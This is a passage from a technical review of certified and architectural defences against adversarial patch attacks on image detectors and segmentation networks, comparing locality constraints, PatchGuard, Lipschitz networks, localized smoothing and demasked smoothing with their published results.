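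The two attacked scores also differ in how much a better attack could lower them. A corner patch of this size cannot affect the 1 × 1 model's outputs over most of the grid, so a better attack would lower its score little. Grad-defense has no such guarantee, and a better patch could lower its score of 64.84. The ranking would reverse only if that score fell by more than 5 points. The stronger per-image patches left Grad-defense with 61.31 on a different set of images, so a reversal is possible.

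### The cost falls mainly on large objects

Saha and colleagues argued that a fixed window would hurt the detection of large objects. The table gives their clean AP for each category, which allows a rough check of this claim.

| Category | Undefended | 1 × 1 filters | Change | Grad-defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 76.96 | 43.04 | −33.9 | 78.26 |
| Train | 87.59 | 54.52 | −33.1 | 85.95 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 51.71 | −28.9 | 81.99 |
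| Bird | 77.19 | 51.15 | −26.0 | 75.49 |
| Bus | 80.61 | 61.86 | −18.8 | 83.11 |
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 69.34 | −9.9 | 76.31 |
| Bottle | 49.70 | 43.48 | −6.2 | 46.41 |
| Car | 79.47 | 73.98 | −5.5 | 80.53 |

Categories with larger objects mostly lost more points. Sofas and trains, which often fill much of a photograph, lost more than 30 points, while cars and bottles lost about 6. Buses and cars are a useful comparison because they appear in similar streets and differ mainly in size. Buses lost more than three times as many points as cars. Birds and aeroplanes fit the pattern less well. Category is only a proxy for size, so grouping objects by the area of their bounding boxes would be a better test.

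Grad-defense also discouraged the use of distant pixels, but it lost almost nothing on sofas, trains and buses. This suggests that the 1 × 1 model had trouble with these categories more because it had to recognise large objects from their parts than because it lost context. Its 182-pixel window can't cover a sofa 350 pixels wide.

Under attack, the 1 × 1 model did better than Grad-defense in seven of the 20 categories. It scored 69.25 on aeroplanes, compared with 50.90 for Grad-defense, and 74.12 on cars, compared with 68.83. But on sofas it scored 42.95, compared with 73.97. A fixed window may therefore suit a detector that only has to find small objects, such as distant traffic lights.

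### Separating the window from the number of weights

The 17-point loss of clean mAP can't be attributed to the smaller window alone, because switching from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1 filters also removed much of the detector's capacity. A layer with 1,024 input and 1,024 output channels has 9.4 million weights with 3 × 3 filters but only 1.0 million with 1 × 1 filters. Layers with new filter shapes also can't reuse pretrained weights directly.

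Work on audio suggests how to separate the effect of the window's size from that of the number of weights. Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2021), in *Receptive Field Regularization Techniques for Audio Classification and Tagging*, controlled the window of a ResNet by changing some of its filters from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1, much as Saha and colleagues did. The input was a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. To vary the number of weights without changing the window, they divided each layer's channels into g groups that don't mix, which leaves the layer with 1/g as many weights. Accuracy varied with the size of the window and not with the number of weights.

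The same control would work for YOLOv2. Keeping the late 3 × 3 filters but dividing their channels into eight groups would remove almost as many weights as the 1 × 1 version did, without shrinking the window. The smaller window would be the main cause of the loss if this detector scored close to 77 on clean images, and the missing weights would be if it scored close to 60. Another test would be to triple the number of channels in the 1 × 1 layers, which would restore roughly the original number of weights while keeping the small window.

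### BagNet and the value of local evidence

Image classifiers can reach good accuracy using small windows, at least when they need only one label per image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. This limits each final feature to a window 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each window for every class, and the model averages these scores over the image.

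BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images with 33-pixel windows, and for 80.5 per cent with 17-pixel windows, which is about the same as AlexNet. The model has no information about how the windows are arranged, so many ImageNet images can evidently be classified without it.

Ordinary classifiers may also combine distant regions less than their receptive fields suggest. Brendel and Bethge hid several squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network combines distant parts in a complicated way, the effects of hiding each square won't add up to the effect of hiding them all. In VGG-16 the effects nearly added up when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between squares.

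A model with a small window can still rely on context if the context fits inside the window. BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for photographs. Strict locality limits how far away the evidence can be, whereas Grad-defense tries to limit the evidence to the object's box.

The small windows may also slow the model down, because BagNet shrinks its feature maps less than ResNet-50 does. Brendel and Bethge processed about 155 images per second with BagNet and 570 with ResNet-50, in batches of 64. Xiang and colleagues found almost no difference, at 12.1 and 11.8 milliseconds per image, so the slowdown seems to depend on the hardware and how it is used.

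### Masking features before adding them up

BagNet alone gives no guarantee against a patch, because its average includes the windows that the patch touches. On a 224 × 224 image, the 17-pixel version has 26 × 26 = 676 windows. A patch 22 pixels wide covers just under 1 per cent of the image and can touch 5 × 5 = 25 of these windows.

Suppose every window contributes 1 point to the correct class and 0 to the others. The patch can erase the points from the 25 windows it affects, leaving the correct class with 651. If it also makes each of those windows contribute 100 points to the same wrong class, that class wins with 2,500.

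PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this with a masking step:

1. Set all negative scores to zero.
2. For each class, find the 5 × 5 block of windows with the highest total score for that class.
3. Remove that block and add up the remaining scores.
4. Choose the class with the highest remaining total.

In the example, the wrong class's score falls from 2,500 to 0 and the correct class's score falls from 651 to 626, so the model gives the right answer.

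The proof covers every possible patch of the assumed size. Let t be a wrong class's total outside the block that the attacker's patch controls, and e the total that the attacker creates inside it. If the defence removes the attacker's block, t remains. If it removes a different block, that block must have scored at least e, so at most t remains. The same argument works when the two blocks partly overlap. The attacker therefore can't raise the wrong class's remaining total above t, which the defender can calculate from the clean image.

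For the correct class, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker erases one block and the defence removes another. If the correct class still wins for every patch position, the image is certified. The table gives the share of images that the model classified correctly without a patch and the share that were certified. ImageNette is an easy 10-class subset of ImageNet.

| Window width | ImageNette, clean (%) | Certified, 1% patch (%) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | Certified, 6.2% patch (%) |
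|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 20.6 |
| 17 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 26.8 |
| 9 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 |

Larger windows always gave better clean accuracy, but the best window for certified accuracy depended on the test. On ImageNette with a small patch, the accuracy lost with 9-pixel windows outweighed the added protection, while on CIFAR-10 with a larger patch, 9-pixel windows were clearly the best. The choice of window should therefore depend on the largest patch the designer expects.

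On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the 17-pixel model scored 55.1 per cent on clean images and had certificates against a 1 per cent patch for 32.3 per cent of images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1 per cent on clean images, but an attack with a 3 per cent patch made nearly all of its predictions wrong.

Training still made a large difference to this fixed architecture. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for 20 extra epochs while hiding the block with the strongest evidence for the correct class. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image from 13.3 to 26.0 per cent, without lowering clean accuracy. The small windows limited how many features a patch could change, and the training kept the model from depending on a single block of features.

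### Why masking doesn't transfer to segmentation

PatchGuard can discard 25 windows because 651 others provide evidence about the same label. But in segmentation, every pixel has its own label, so if a strictly local network discards the features at a pixel, no other features contain the evidence needed to label it.

In the example with a 100-pixel patch and 17-pixel windows, masking would remove the features behind 13,456 outputs, leaving those outputs blank. The other 159,600 outputs don't need masking because the patch can't affect them. A second network could fill in the blank outputs from the surrounding labels, but its outputs would then depend on more distant pixels, and the original bound would no longer apply.

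Detection falls between the two tasks. A large object covers many cells, so a detector could score each part separately, remove the most suspicious block and add up the remaining scores, but a small object may lie entirely within the removed block. Xiang and colleagues leave detection and segmentation to future work, and certificates for segmentation need a different method.

### Filters that weaken with distance

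Some architectures favour nearby pixels without excluding distant ones. Koutini and colleagues multiply each filter by fixed numbers that shrink towards its edges, a technique they call filter damping:

output = (W ⊙ C) ∗ input + b

Here W contains the weights that the network learns, C the fixed damping numbers and b the bias, and ∗ is the convolution. Along one axis, a position at distance d from the centre of the filter has the damping number

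C = 1 − m × d / d_max

where d_max is the distance from the centre to the edge, and m sets the strength. In the paper's printed version, the centre of a three-wide filter is half a position off, which is probably a slip. With m = 0.9, the intended numbers are presumably 0.1, 1 and 0.1. With m = 0 the filter is an ordinary one, and with m = 1 it becomes a 1 × 1 filter.

The earlier random-step argument gives a rough idea of the effect. If the three learned weights are equal, a step in an ordinary filter has a variance of 2/3. After damping, the weights have shares of 1/12, 10/12 and 1/12, and the variance falls to 1/6, which halves the standard deviation of the ERF. For 20 layers, the standard deviation falls from about 3.7 pixels to 1.8, while the theoretical receptive field stays 41 pixels wide.

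Damping makes it harder for a network to learn to use distant image regions but doesn't prevent it, because training can undo the effect by learning outer weights ten times as large. It adds almost no computation to training, and designers can multiply the damping factors into the weights afterwards, so the finished network runs at its usual speed.

Koutini and colleagues tested damping on recognising places, such as a park or a city centre, from sound recordings. Without damping, the network reached an accuracy of at least 0.76 only when its theoretical receptive field was between about 50 and 200 pixels wide. Damping along the frequency axis extended that range to about 450 pixels. It also shrank the measured ERF of the wide networks without changing the number of weights. *Low-Complexity Models for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) also reports improvements from damping along this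 axis.

These experiments tested the networks on new recordings but not against attacks. Small receptive fields also suit audio unusually well. When the receptive field exceeded about 200 pixels, Koutini and colleagues' undamped networks fitted the training data better but did worse on new recordings, whereas wider context usually helps in segmentation. Damping a segmentation network would be easy to try, but it wouldn't limit the influence of distant regions through a pooling module or global attention.

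Local-window attention is another compromise. Swin, the transformer in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, normally computes attention within windows of 7 × 7 tokens and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread between them. It also merges tokens in deeper stages, so a window grows from 28 × 28 pixels in the first stage to 224 × 224 in the last. Swin is therefore only loosely local on an ordinary photograph, which fits its middling results in that comparison.

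### Evidence in favour of very large filters

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, found that networks with very large filters are robust in image classification, which suggests that long reach is not harmful in general. They tested RepLKNet, which has filters up to 31 positions wide and an unusually large ERF, and trained a second version with the large filters cut to 3 × 3. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last row.

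| Test | 31 × 31 filters | 3 × 3 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen because they fool an ordinary classifier | 29.4 | 14.6 |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions of the whole image | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| Paintings, drawings and other renditions | 43.9 | 32.9 |
| Points lost when half of the foreground information is blacked out | 25.1 | 61.8 |

The comparison doesn't include the 3 × 3 version's accuracy on ordinary images, so part of the gap may reflect a weaker classifier. In a smaller experiment that does include this measure, Chen and colleagues widened the filters of another network, ConvNeXt-T, from 3 to 51. Accuracy rose from 79.4 to 81.6 per cent on ordinary images and from 5.2 to 10.7 per cent on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

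Their background test bears most directly on context. They replaced an object's background with one from another image of the same class, and with one from a random class. RepLKNet's accuracy was 4.1 points lower with the random-class background than with the same-class one, compared with drops of 7.3 points for ResNet-50, 6.8 for a large ViT and 4.6 for BiT, a convolutional network with small filters. A model can therefore have a very large ERF and still depend relatively little on whether the background fits the object. The test didn't include the 3 × 3 version of RepLKNet, so filter size may not be the reason.

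Chen and colleagues also used three adversarial attacks that made faint changes to the whole image. RepLKNet did better than ResNet-50 and ViT against each, but the evidence is fairly weak. The first attack took a single step, and the second, projected gradient descent, took only five in the test that varied the size of the changes. The third created its images on a different network, one for the convolutional models and another for the transformers, so its success rates aren't fully comparable.

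None of these tests used an adversarial patch. The blacked-out squares come closest, but they only remove information and don't add misleading information as an adversarial patch does. A wide receptive field can help when evidence is missing, as it can with localised noise, but the same connections could also spread the effect of a patch. Chen and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the case for locality as a defence against remote patches, but they are a good reason to expect more local models to do worse when part of an object is hidden or badly corrupted.

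Limiting the use of distant regions may harm segmentation more when it is done with a fixed window than with a training penalty. A strictly local network has almost no information for labeling pixels in the middle of a large black square. A network trained with a penalty keeps its connections to the surroundings, although it may have learned to ignore them.

### Choosing between them

A designer could also combine a fixed window with a penalty. The window would have to be wide enough for the largest objects the model must recognise, and would guarantee that nothing beyond it matters. The penalty would discourage the model from using the whole window for small objects. Saha and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

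Only the first three rows of the table are directly comparable, since they give mAP under the same corner attack. The BagNet row gives classification accuracy on ImageNette with a 1 per cent patch.

| Approach | Clean | Attacked | Guarantee | Adapts to object size | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | None | Not explicitly | Ordinary training |
| Grad-defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | None | Yes, through the object's box | Same architecture, but training must differentiate through a gradient |
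| YOLOv2 with late 1 × 1 filters | 59.6 | 59.6 | Class and objectness scores can't change if the patch lies outside their windows | No | New late layers, with less computation per step |
| BagNet-17 with PatchGuard | 95.2 | At least 89.0 | The image's label can't change, if the image has a certificate | No | New architecture and 20 extra epochs with masking |
| Damped filters | Often higher in audio tests | Not tested | None | No | Almost no extra computation, but the network must be retrained |

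## What can be guaranteed about a trained model

A penalty such as Grad-defense gives no guarantee, unlike a fixed window. Even if the trained network's measured effective receptive field (ERF) is tiny, the ERF covers only small changes around particular images. A guarantee needs a limit on how much distant pixels can change the output, and that limit must hold for every image the attacker could produce.

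### From measured slopes to a bound

Let m be a pixel's margin, which is the score of the class predicted on the clean image minus the highest other score. Suppose that changes to the distant pixels never move m by more than L units per unit of Euclidean distance between the two images:

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖₂

The label then can't change while L × ‖x′ − x‖₂ is smaller than m(x). An L that satisfies this condition everywhere is a Lipschitz constant.

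If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing all 30,000 values in a 100 × 100 colour patch can shift the input by up to √30,000, or about 173. No such patch can therefore overcome a margin of 1 if L is below 1/173, or about 0.006. If the patch covers uniform mid-grey, however, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the largest shift is about 87 and L can be twice as large.

This requirement is very strict. The earlier linear example has a gradient of only 0.001 per value, but the Euclidean length of that gradient is 0.001 × 173, or about 0.17, which misses the requirement by a factor of about 30.

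The bound must also cover slopes that never appear on natural images. In the gated example, the slope for "far" reaches 5 under a patch, so L must be at least 5. With L = 5, a rise of 10 units gives a limit of 50, which is valid but loose, since the output moves by only 20.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, but this bound can grow quickly with depth. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 117. Researchers therefore either design the layers to keep the product small or change how the model makes its predictions.

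### Counting the predictions that survive together

An attacker who wants to change many pixel labels has to do it with a single altered image. A certificate that checks every pixel separately doesn't account for this, so it can greatly understate how many labels are safe.

Suppose the squared changes to an image can add up to at most 1. Output A depends only on the left half of the image and output B only on the right half, and changing either output takes a total of 0.6. Checking the outputs separately guarantees neither prediction, because each could be changed within the limit. But changing both would take 1.2, so at least one must stay the same.

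The attacker's budget has to be in squared units here, because the total squared length of changes to separate regions is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose changing each of two outputs requires a change of Euclidean length 0.6 in a separate region. Changing both then requires a length of √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85, so an attacker limited to a length of 1 could change both, even though the two lengths sum to 1.2.

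The two ways of counting differ only in the order of the operations:

separate count = Σₙ min over x′ of [output n survives x′]

collective count = min over x′ of Σₙ [output n survives x′]

Each bracket equals 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes. The collective count is never smaller than the separate one, and it is larger when the outputs depend on different parts of the image, which is why locality helps. If A and B both depended on the same pixels in the same way, a single change of size 0.6 could alter both.

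A collective certificate guarantees that a certain number of predictions will not change, but not which ones. In the example, the attacker can still choose to change A. Someone who wants to hide one pedestrian can use the whole budget on that pedestrian, so the separate check is the relevant one for that threat.

### Smoothing with more noise far away

Randomized smoothing can certify the outputs of any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label at each pixel. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a label wins a share q of the votes, no change shorter than

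σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.2 and 99 per cent of the votes, the certified radius is 0.47. The method works because a shift that is small compared with the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it can't swing the vote very far. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the network less accurate.

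SegCertify, an earlier method for segmentation, uses equal noise everywhere and checks each pixel separately. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, instead use noise that grows with distance. They divide the image into a grid and smooth the predictions in each cell with their own noise pattern. If a cell lies D cells away, counted along whichever axis is longer, its noise is

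σ(D) = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) × D / W

where W is the number of columns. The prediction then survives any change for which

Σ (x′_d − x_d)² / σ_d² < Φ⁻¹(q)²

where d runs over all the input values. A change in a noisier cell counts for less. The table shows a 3 × 5 grid with σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1, for a label that wins 99 per cent of the votes. The radius applies when the attacker changes only cells at that distance.

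| Distance in cells | Noise | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.93 |

The method thus turns soft locality into a guarantee. If a network hardly uses distant cells, its votes stay stable despite the heavy noise there, which gives it a large radius against distant changes. The radius shrinks everywhere if the network relies on those cells, because the noise then makes it lose votes.

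### The linear program

The final step finds the attacker's best way to divide the budget. Let b_d be the squared change to input value d, w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ = 1/σ_d² its weight for output n, and η⁽ⁿ⁾ = Φ⁻¹(q)² the amount that output n can withstand. The certificate is the solution of

minimise Σₙ tₙ

subject to Σ_d w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ b_d ≥ (1 − tₙ) η⁽ⁿ⁾ for every n, and Σ_d b_d ≤ ε²

Here tₙ is 1 if output n is safe and 0 if it isn't, and ε is the largest allowed length of the change. Under the first constraint, the attacker can set tₙ to 0 only by using enough of the allowed change on the inputs that matter to output n. The minimum is a number of outputs that are guaranteed to stay safe.

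In an example with two cells and one output each, the noise is 0.2 on an output's own cell and 0.8 on the other, and η = 1 for both outputs. The weights are 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.8², or about 1.56. Defeating one certificate takes a squared change of 1/25 = 0.04 in that output's own cell, which is a length of 0.20. Defeating both takes a squared change of 1 / (25 + 1.56) = 0.038 in each cell, for a total of 0.075 and a length of 0.27. If the change is limited to a length between 0.20 and 0.27, the linear program guarantees one output, while separate checks guarantee none.

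Images have too many pixels for this to be solved directly, so Schuchardt and colleagues let all outputs in a cell share one noise pattern and group outputs with similar values of η. They also allow tₙ to be a fraction. This can only lower the guaranteed count, so the result remains valid.

### How well localized smoothing works

Schuchardt and colleagues trained U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC images reduced to half size. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained for 512 epochs, adding noise from the same distribution they later used for certification. For localized smoothing, they created a separate noisy version of each image for every grid cell.

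This kind of training should encourage locality, because the network has to label a cell while heavy noise hides the details of distant ones. Of the methods in this section, it is the most similar to the training methods in the earlier sections. But Schuchardt and colleagues did not compare the networks' ERFs, so how much more local they became is unknown.

With 10,240 noisy samples for each output pixel, localized smoothing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and certified radius than SegCertify for all models with an mIoU above 35.3 per cent. For example, SegCertify with equal noise of 0.1 gave an mIoU of 46.3 per cent and an average certified radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing with noise between 0.09 and 0.2 gave 52.4 per cent and 0.25. The linear program was essential because, for one model, certifying each pixel separately gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45, while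 the collective certificate, which uses the linear program, guaranteed some predictions up to 1.15.

That comparison favours localized smoothing, because it uses separate noisy images for each of the 15 cells and so 15 times as many in total. The table shows how the result depends on the network and on how the samples are counted.

| Network and data | Samples for localized smoothing | Where it beat equal noise |
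|---|---|---|
| U-Net forced to use one quarter of the image at a time, PASCAL VOC | Same total | Same mIoU, larger average radius |
| Ordinary U-Net, PASCAL VOC | Same number per pixel | mIoU above 35.3% |
| Ordinary U-Net, PASCAL VOC | Same total | mIoU of 52.4–57.8%, or above 60.8% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | Same number per pixel | mIoU below 21% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | Same total | mIoU below 11% |

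On Cityscapes, localized smoothing did better only with networks too inaccurate to be useful. Schuchardt and colleagues offer three explanations. To save computation, they trained those networks with equal noise across the image, which doesn't match the noise used for certification. The grid distances may also be a poor guide to which regions DeepLabV3 uses, or its dilated convolutions may make it less local than U-Net. If the last explanation is right, training for locality could improve the certificates, but they did not test this.

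The sampling is slow. On an A100 graphics processor, 153,600 samples for one image took 70 seconds with U-Net on PASCAL VOC and 20 minutes with DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. Solving the linear program added less than 3 seconds in both cases. Because the method estimates the votes from samples, each certificate holds with a probability of 99 per cent.

### Networks with a built-in limit

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling by building a version of DeepLabV3 in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants small. They exclude attention because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, and replace batch normalisation with a step that only centres the values.

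Their L limits the movement of all the scores together, so the calculation for one pixel needs an extra factor. The top score can fall while the runner-up rises, and if each moves by Lε/√2, the margin shrinks by √2 × Lε. A pixel is therefore safe up to a radius of

R = margin / (√2 × L)

To guarantee that a full-strength 100 × 100 patch cannot change a prediction with a margin of 1, L for the whole network would have to be below about 0.004. If the guarantee used the margin's own sensitivity instead, the limit would be about 0.006.

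The shared limit also gives a collective certificate. An attack can change several pixels only if Σ R² ≤ ε² over those pixels. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1. Each looks vulnerable on its own. The two smallest squares add up to 0.0089, which is within the limit of 0.01, but adding the third gives 0.017, so the attacker can change at most two. The method finds the worst case for a whole image by sorting the pixels by radius, from smallest to largest, and counting how many fit within the limit, which takes almost no time.

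The table compares certified pixel accuracy on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images. SegCertify used an unconstrained network trained with noise.

| ε | Method | Network passes | Certified accuracy (%) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 60 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60 s |
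| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times as fast as SegCertify, and its guarantee has no risk of sampling error. With enough samples, however, SegCertify certifies more pixels.

The constraint also lowers accuracy on clean images. When Massena and colleagues trained purely for accuracy, the Lipschitz network reached an mIoU of 51.8 per cent, compared with 64.6 for the same architecture without constraints. Its margins were still too small for useful certificates, so they changed the training loss to favour wider margins, which lowers accuracy further. Training took 2.4 times as long as usual with batches of 30 images, but only 9 per cent longer with batches of 100.

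Certified pixel accuracy is a poor measure of what is guaranteed for small objects, because roads and buildings can keep it high even when almost nothing is guaranteed about pedestrians. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the clean IoU was 47.4 per cent, but the guaranteed IoU fell to 31.8 per cent at ε = 0.01 and to 3.8 per cent at ε = 0.1.

This certificate also does not account for locality, because the same L applies to a change beside a pixel and to one on the far side of the image. If two networks had equal margins and equal L, they would get the same radius, even if one was trained to ignore distant regions and the other relied on them. Massena and colleagues suggest that future work use information about receptive fields to tighten the bound.

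Other methods give less certain guarantees in order to run faster or at larger scale. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation, using a small network in place of the full model. Conformal guarantees generally apply to randomly drawn cases, so they offer weaker protection against someone who searches for the worst case.

### Why these certificates don't cover patches

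Localized smoothing and Lipschitz networks certify predictions against changes with a small Euclidean length, but the change made by a patch can be much larger. A change of length 0.17, spread evenly over a 100 × 100 colour patch, moves each value by about 0.001, or a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A full-strength patch can have a length 1,000 times as large.

The largest collective radius in the U-Net example is 1.15, too small to cover one pixel changing from black to white, a change of length √3, or about 1.73. The individual certificates allow larger changes at a distance. In the grid example, an output four cells away has a radius of 1.93, enough for one such pixel but not for two.

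Stronger noise could in principle certify a shift of 173. With 99 per cent of the votes, the noise on the distant region would need a standard deviation of about 74 times the full pixel range, which would leave nothing in that region visible. Deleting the region is simpler, because the attacker's pattern then never reaches the network.

### Demasked smoothing

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, give a guarantee that holds whatever an adversarial patch contains. Their method, demasked smoothing, hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting network and runs an ordinary segmentation network on each result. It works with any segmentation model and doesn't require retraining. The defender only has to assume a maximum patch size.

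It has two modes. Certified recovery keeps the label correct despite the patch:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch.
2. Make five masked copies, so that each column is visible in exactly one copy.
3. Inpaint and segment every copy, then take a majority vote at each pixel.
4. Certify the pixels at which all five copies agree.

A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. The other three still vote for the original label, so the prediction doesn't change. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

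Certified detection guarantees only that an attack will be noticed. The method outputs the ordinary network's label map and compares it with the label maps for a series of copies of the image, each with a masked strip in a different position. At least one strip covers the patch completely, so that copy is the same as it would have been for the clean image. If a pixel's label on the attacked image matches its label in every copy, it matches the label from the copy that hides the patch. If the pixel also passed this check on the clean image, its label must be unchanged. If any copy gives a different label, the method raises an alert at that pixel.

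The table gives results on ADE20K in per cent. "Certified" means the share of pixels that are both correct and certified.

| Model | Ordinary mIoU | Detection: certified, 1% patch | Detection: false alerts | Recovery: mIoU | Recovery: certified, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | 53.1 | 63.6 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 46.2 |
| Swin-B | 48.1 | 61.4 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 46.1 |
| PSPNet | 44.4 | 60.6 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 44.9 |

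Detection leaves the clean label map unchanged but raises false alerts on about a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels. An attacker can also trigger alerts deliberately, so the system needs a safe way to respond to them. Recovery avoids alerts but cuts clean mIoU by more than half, because each copy contains only about a fifth of the real image.

Certificates mostly cover large regions here too. With BEiT-B in recovery mode, the guaranteed recall averaged 41 per cent over classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the image, but only 13 per cent over all classes. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object completely. Yatsura and colleagues certify only recall, because an uncertified pixel could take any label, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the model labelling pedestrians where there are none in the uncertified part of the scene. *PatchDEMUX* (2025),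 a related method for classifiers that give an image several labels, certifies precision as well.

Certifying the 2,000 validation images with BEiT-B on five V100 GPUs took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or roughly 11 and 18 seconds of GPU time per image. The method was much faster than localized smoothing in the experiments above, but it is still too slow to use in a moving car.

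These rates are for clean test images, but in use the system may receive an image that already contains a patch. Recovery can still certify that image, because it differs from the original by only one patch. To estimate how often this would succeed, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once, which requires nine masked copies. With patches covering 0.1 per cent of the image, they certified 42 per cent of pixels on ADE20K.

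### A guarantee that depends on context

Demasked smoothing doesn't require a model that relies mainly on nearby image regions. PSPNet was easy to attack through distant regions in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, yet its certified rates with demasked smoothing are close to those of the other models.

The method relies heavily on context. Each pixel is visible in only one of the five recovery copies, so in the other four the method has to infer the pixel's label from its surroundings. In a test on 200 images, replacing the inpainted content with black columns lowered the certified share from 47 to 19 per cent for recovery and from 63 to 21 per cent for detection.

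Training the segmentation network to ignore distant regions could help or hurt. The inpainting network would still use the surroundings to fill the gaps, and a more local segmentation network might spread fewer inpainting mistakes to other pixels. But it would also have less information to correct a badly filled gap.

A certificate that covers only remote patches could be easier to obtain. For each pixel, detection could use square masks and check only those needed to hide patches at least r pixels away. The proof would still hold for those patches, and the pixel's surroundings would stay visible in every copy, which should reduce false alerts. This would require many more masks than using columns. Yatsura and colleagues did not test this version.

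### Training the bound itself

Training can also contribute directly to a proof of robustness. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches, training image classifiers with interval bounds. These bounds give the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take, whatever the patch contains. Training then improves the worst score within those limits.

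The gated example shows how bounding the output differs from a gradient penalty. If valid pixels can give "far" any value from 0 to 14, then 5 max(0, far − 10) ranges from 0 to 20. With near = −3, the output ranges from −3 to 17, so the bound shows that a patch could change the label. A loss on the upper end of that range would push the network to remove the hidden connection, even though the connection's gradient is zero on every natural image.

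This approach is hard to scale because the ranges usually become looser with every layer, and a patch can appear in thousands of positions, each of which needs its own bound. Chiang and colleagues reduced the computation by training on only some of the positions. Yatsura and colleagues note that a later method based on masking was significantly more accurate and worked on ImageNet. For segmentation, Massena and colleagues report that even the leading competitions for formal verification include only simple networks with under a million parameters.

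### Where each guarantee comes from

| Guarantee | Part from training | Part from architecture | Part from the inference procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | None, only accuracy | The whole limit on reach | None |
| Localized smoothing | Stable votes under noise | None required, but a more local network gains more | Noise, voting and the linear program |
| Lipschitz certificate | Wide margins | The limit on L | One pass, then sorting the pixels by radius |
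| Demasked smoothing | None beyond ordinary training | None | Masks, inpainting and agreement between copies |
| Interval bounds | Narrower ranges for the outputs | Layers simple enough to bound | Computing the ranges for each image |

Of these methods, localized smoothing is the most likely to give a stronger guarantee for a network that has learned to use distant regions less. A direct test would train the same U-Net on the same noise with and without a penalty on distant gradients, then compare the certified radii at equal mIoU. A larger radius with the penalty would show that it had made the network's votes more stable under distant noise, which a lower ERF alone can't show.
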